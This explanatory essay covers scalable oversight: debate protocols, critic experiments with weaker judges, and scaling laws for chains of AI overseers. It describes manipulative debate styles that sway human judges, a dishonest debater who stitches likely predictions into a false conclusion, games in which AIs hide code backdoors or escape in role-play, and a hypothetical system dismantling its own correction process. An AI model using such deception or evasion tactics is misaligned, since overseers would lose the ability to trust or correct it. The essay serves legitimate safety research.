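Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One AI writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with s steps, the judge needs at most

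log₂ s + 3

bits, where log₂ s bits identify the step and the other three are its result and its two inputs. For a million steps this is about 23 bits. But a bit is a unit of data, and reading few bits saves little time if the person needs a week to understand what they mean. The result also assumes perfect debaters again.

Writing everything out is expensive, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the argument short:

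1. Alice states an answer and splits the case for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one claim in ten is false and neither AI knows which. Bob gives every claim a 90% chance of being true. Any claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and after a second round it is off by about 1. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that neither of them can find.

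The drawback is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way. Only *stable* arguments are safe from this. An argument is stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each of its parts has at most a probability ε of being wrong, where ρ (rho) is a fixed and preferably small number. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to be right is much more fragile. If one random step is always wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

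Even a stable argument may give a weak training signal. Alice's guaranteed average payoff for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of smaller claims. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the payoff from a single round can be as high as 1. The theory is also still changing, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Do critics help a weaker judge?

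*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises experiments from before 2025, which gave mixed results. Debate helped judges who couldn't see the text a question was about, but helped less when they could see everything. AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and computer programs, though they sometimes invented flaws. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a 2022 study in which people working with an AI answered questions better than people or the AI did alone, and adds that the benefits of this teamwork depend heavily on the task.

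Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions with only the proposer's argument, an arrangement called *consultancy*. The researchers scored the judge from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

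| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (no clear effect) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (no clear effect) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A stronger critic is not enough if the judge accepts all its claims unchecked. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues could not fully separate this explanation from general differences in ability.

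Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. This is the more useful kind of improvement because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Almost all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique takes much less work than a full debate, which would matter for a robot that needs a judgment on every action. But the experiment involved no training. In training, the proposer would learn which wrong solutions the critic misses, and further rounds might then become useful.

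### Can a debater talk people into the wrong verdict?

The judges in those tests were AIs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate between two AIs about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: leaning on first impressions, committing logical fallacies, using impressive jargon or arguing at greater length. Verdicts shifted towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points, plus or minus about 6. The truthful side was the manipulative one in half of these debates, so people were responding to the style. The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked.

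The researchers used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average debater's rhetoric may be less persuasive. More importantly, they rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so nobody pointed out the manipulation. In debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, the opponent is supposed to do that. The study therefore shows that people are vulnerable to manipulation when nobody challenges it, but not how well a trained opponent could protect them.

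Irving and colleagues expected some of this trouble, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and keeping statements short so that manipulating a judge would take many of them. They also proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, because a debate hasn't settled the question if each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end.

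### Do errors grow along the chain?

When AI assistants help to judge other AIs, one assistant's mistake can harm the next one's training. In the amplification experiments, the overseer and its assistants were slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper, because several smaller answers had to be right. Suppose each question depends on two smaller ones, and the simplest answers are right 99% of the time. A question five levels up depends on 32 simple answers, which are all right only about 72% of the time. Leike and colleagues did not settle whether errors would accumulate like this. They suggested using several assistants for the same job or training some to look for mistakes, which helps only if the assistants don't all make the same mistakes.

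Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate the risk for a chain in which each AI oversees a slightly stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. If the ratings are E₁ for the overseer and E₂ for the opponent, the overseer wins with probability

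p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

and every link in the chain has to hold. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both models are equally capable, and the AI to be overseen is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step the two advantages cancel out, and oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one AI in between, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three in between, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them to go wrong.

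For a real gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these rates of success with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

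Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in debates, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the game with backdoor code, extra ability helped opponents more than it helped overseers. These are simple games played by early 2025 models that were following instructions to deceive, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. But the results do show that we can't assume adding assistants makes oversight reliable.

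### Yudkowsky's objections

Even perfect judgments cover only the cases that people judged. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this a central objection to Christiano's programme. He expected a system trained on good judgments to match most of them but to contain odd exceptions, which he called "squiggles". Image classifiers have a similar flaw, since a change too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel a picture. A powerful system considers many unusual plans, so it is likely to come across its own exceptions. If it then helps to train a successor, it may pass them on. Yudkowsky compared Christiano's recursion to building an aeroplane by joining birds together, which wouldn't help someone who doesn't understand flight and which someone who does understand it wouldn't need.

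Leike and colleagues accept part of the objection. They warn that an agent can behave badly even with a correct reward, for instance because it explored too little during training to find the behaviour the reward favours.

Christiano replied that he planned to keep training the system on whatever strange cases it produced, rather than train it only on ordinary cases before using it on strange ones. He thought the harder problem was a mistake that nobody could undo, such as the system dismantling the process meant to correct it. To prevent this, he hoped to train for a wide safety margin, which requires less precision than matching human judgment everywhere. The delivery robot could misjudge many parcels and still be safe if it never went within two metres of a staircase. This is a good answer when people can say in advance what to avoid, but it is weaker against a system that finds a kind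 of danger nobody has thought of.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could show a system is safe by checking its reasoning step by step, because much of intelligence is never put into words. Someone who could talk about Go but couldn't learn from playing it would be missing something essential. Debate partly solves this problem. A beginner can't judge a champion program's move, but another copy of the program can play the strongest reply, and the two can continue until the beginner can read the score. This tests the program's intuition without anyone having to understand it. People can test a robot's sense of balance in a similar way, by watching whether it falls over, but ordinary ratings already work in such cases.

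### What a robot would add

None of these experiments involved a physical robot, and some of the difficulties are specific to robots. Irving and colleagues suggested letting a reward model judge most of the debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI judges like this, which are cheap to run, are usually weaker than the systems they oversee.

The debaters also need evidence that neither can fake, such as the real pixels the judge saw in the digit game. If two AIs disagree about whether the laboratory corridor was empty and no camera recorded it, the judge can't tell which one is right, however well they argue.

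A dishonest debater can also combine predictions that are each likely to be true into a conclusion that is probably false. Suppose a route passes through ten corridors, each of which has an 80% chance of being clear. The debater predicts, one corridor at a time, that each will be clear. Every prediction is reasonable, so its opponent can't attack any of them, but the chance that all ten come true is only 11%. Irving and colleagues had no general solution to this in 2018. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for chance, but they require written reasoning that a person could check, which the simpler robot controllers don't produce.
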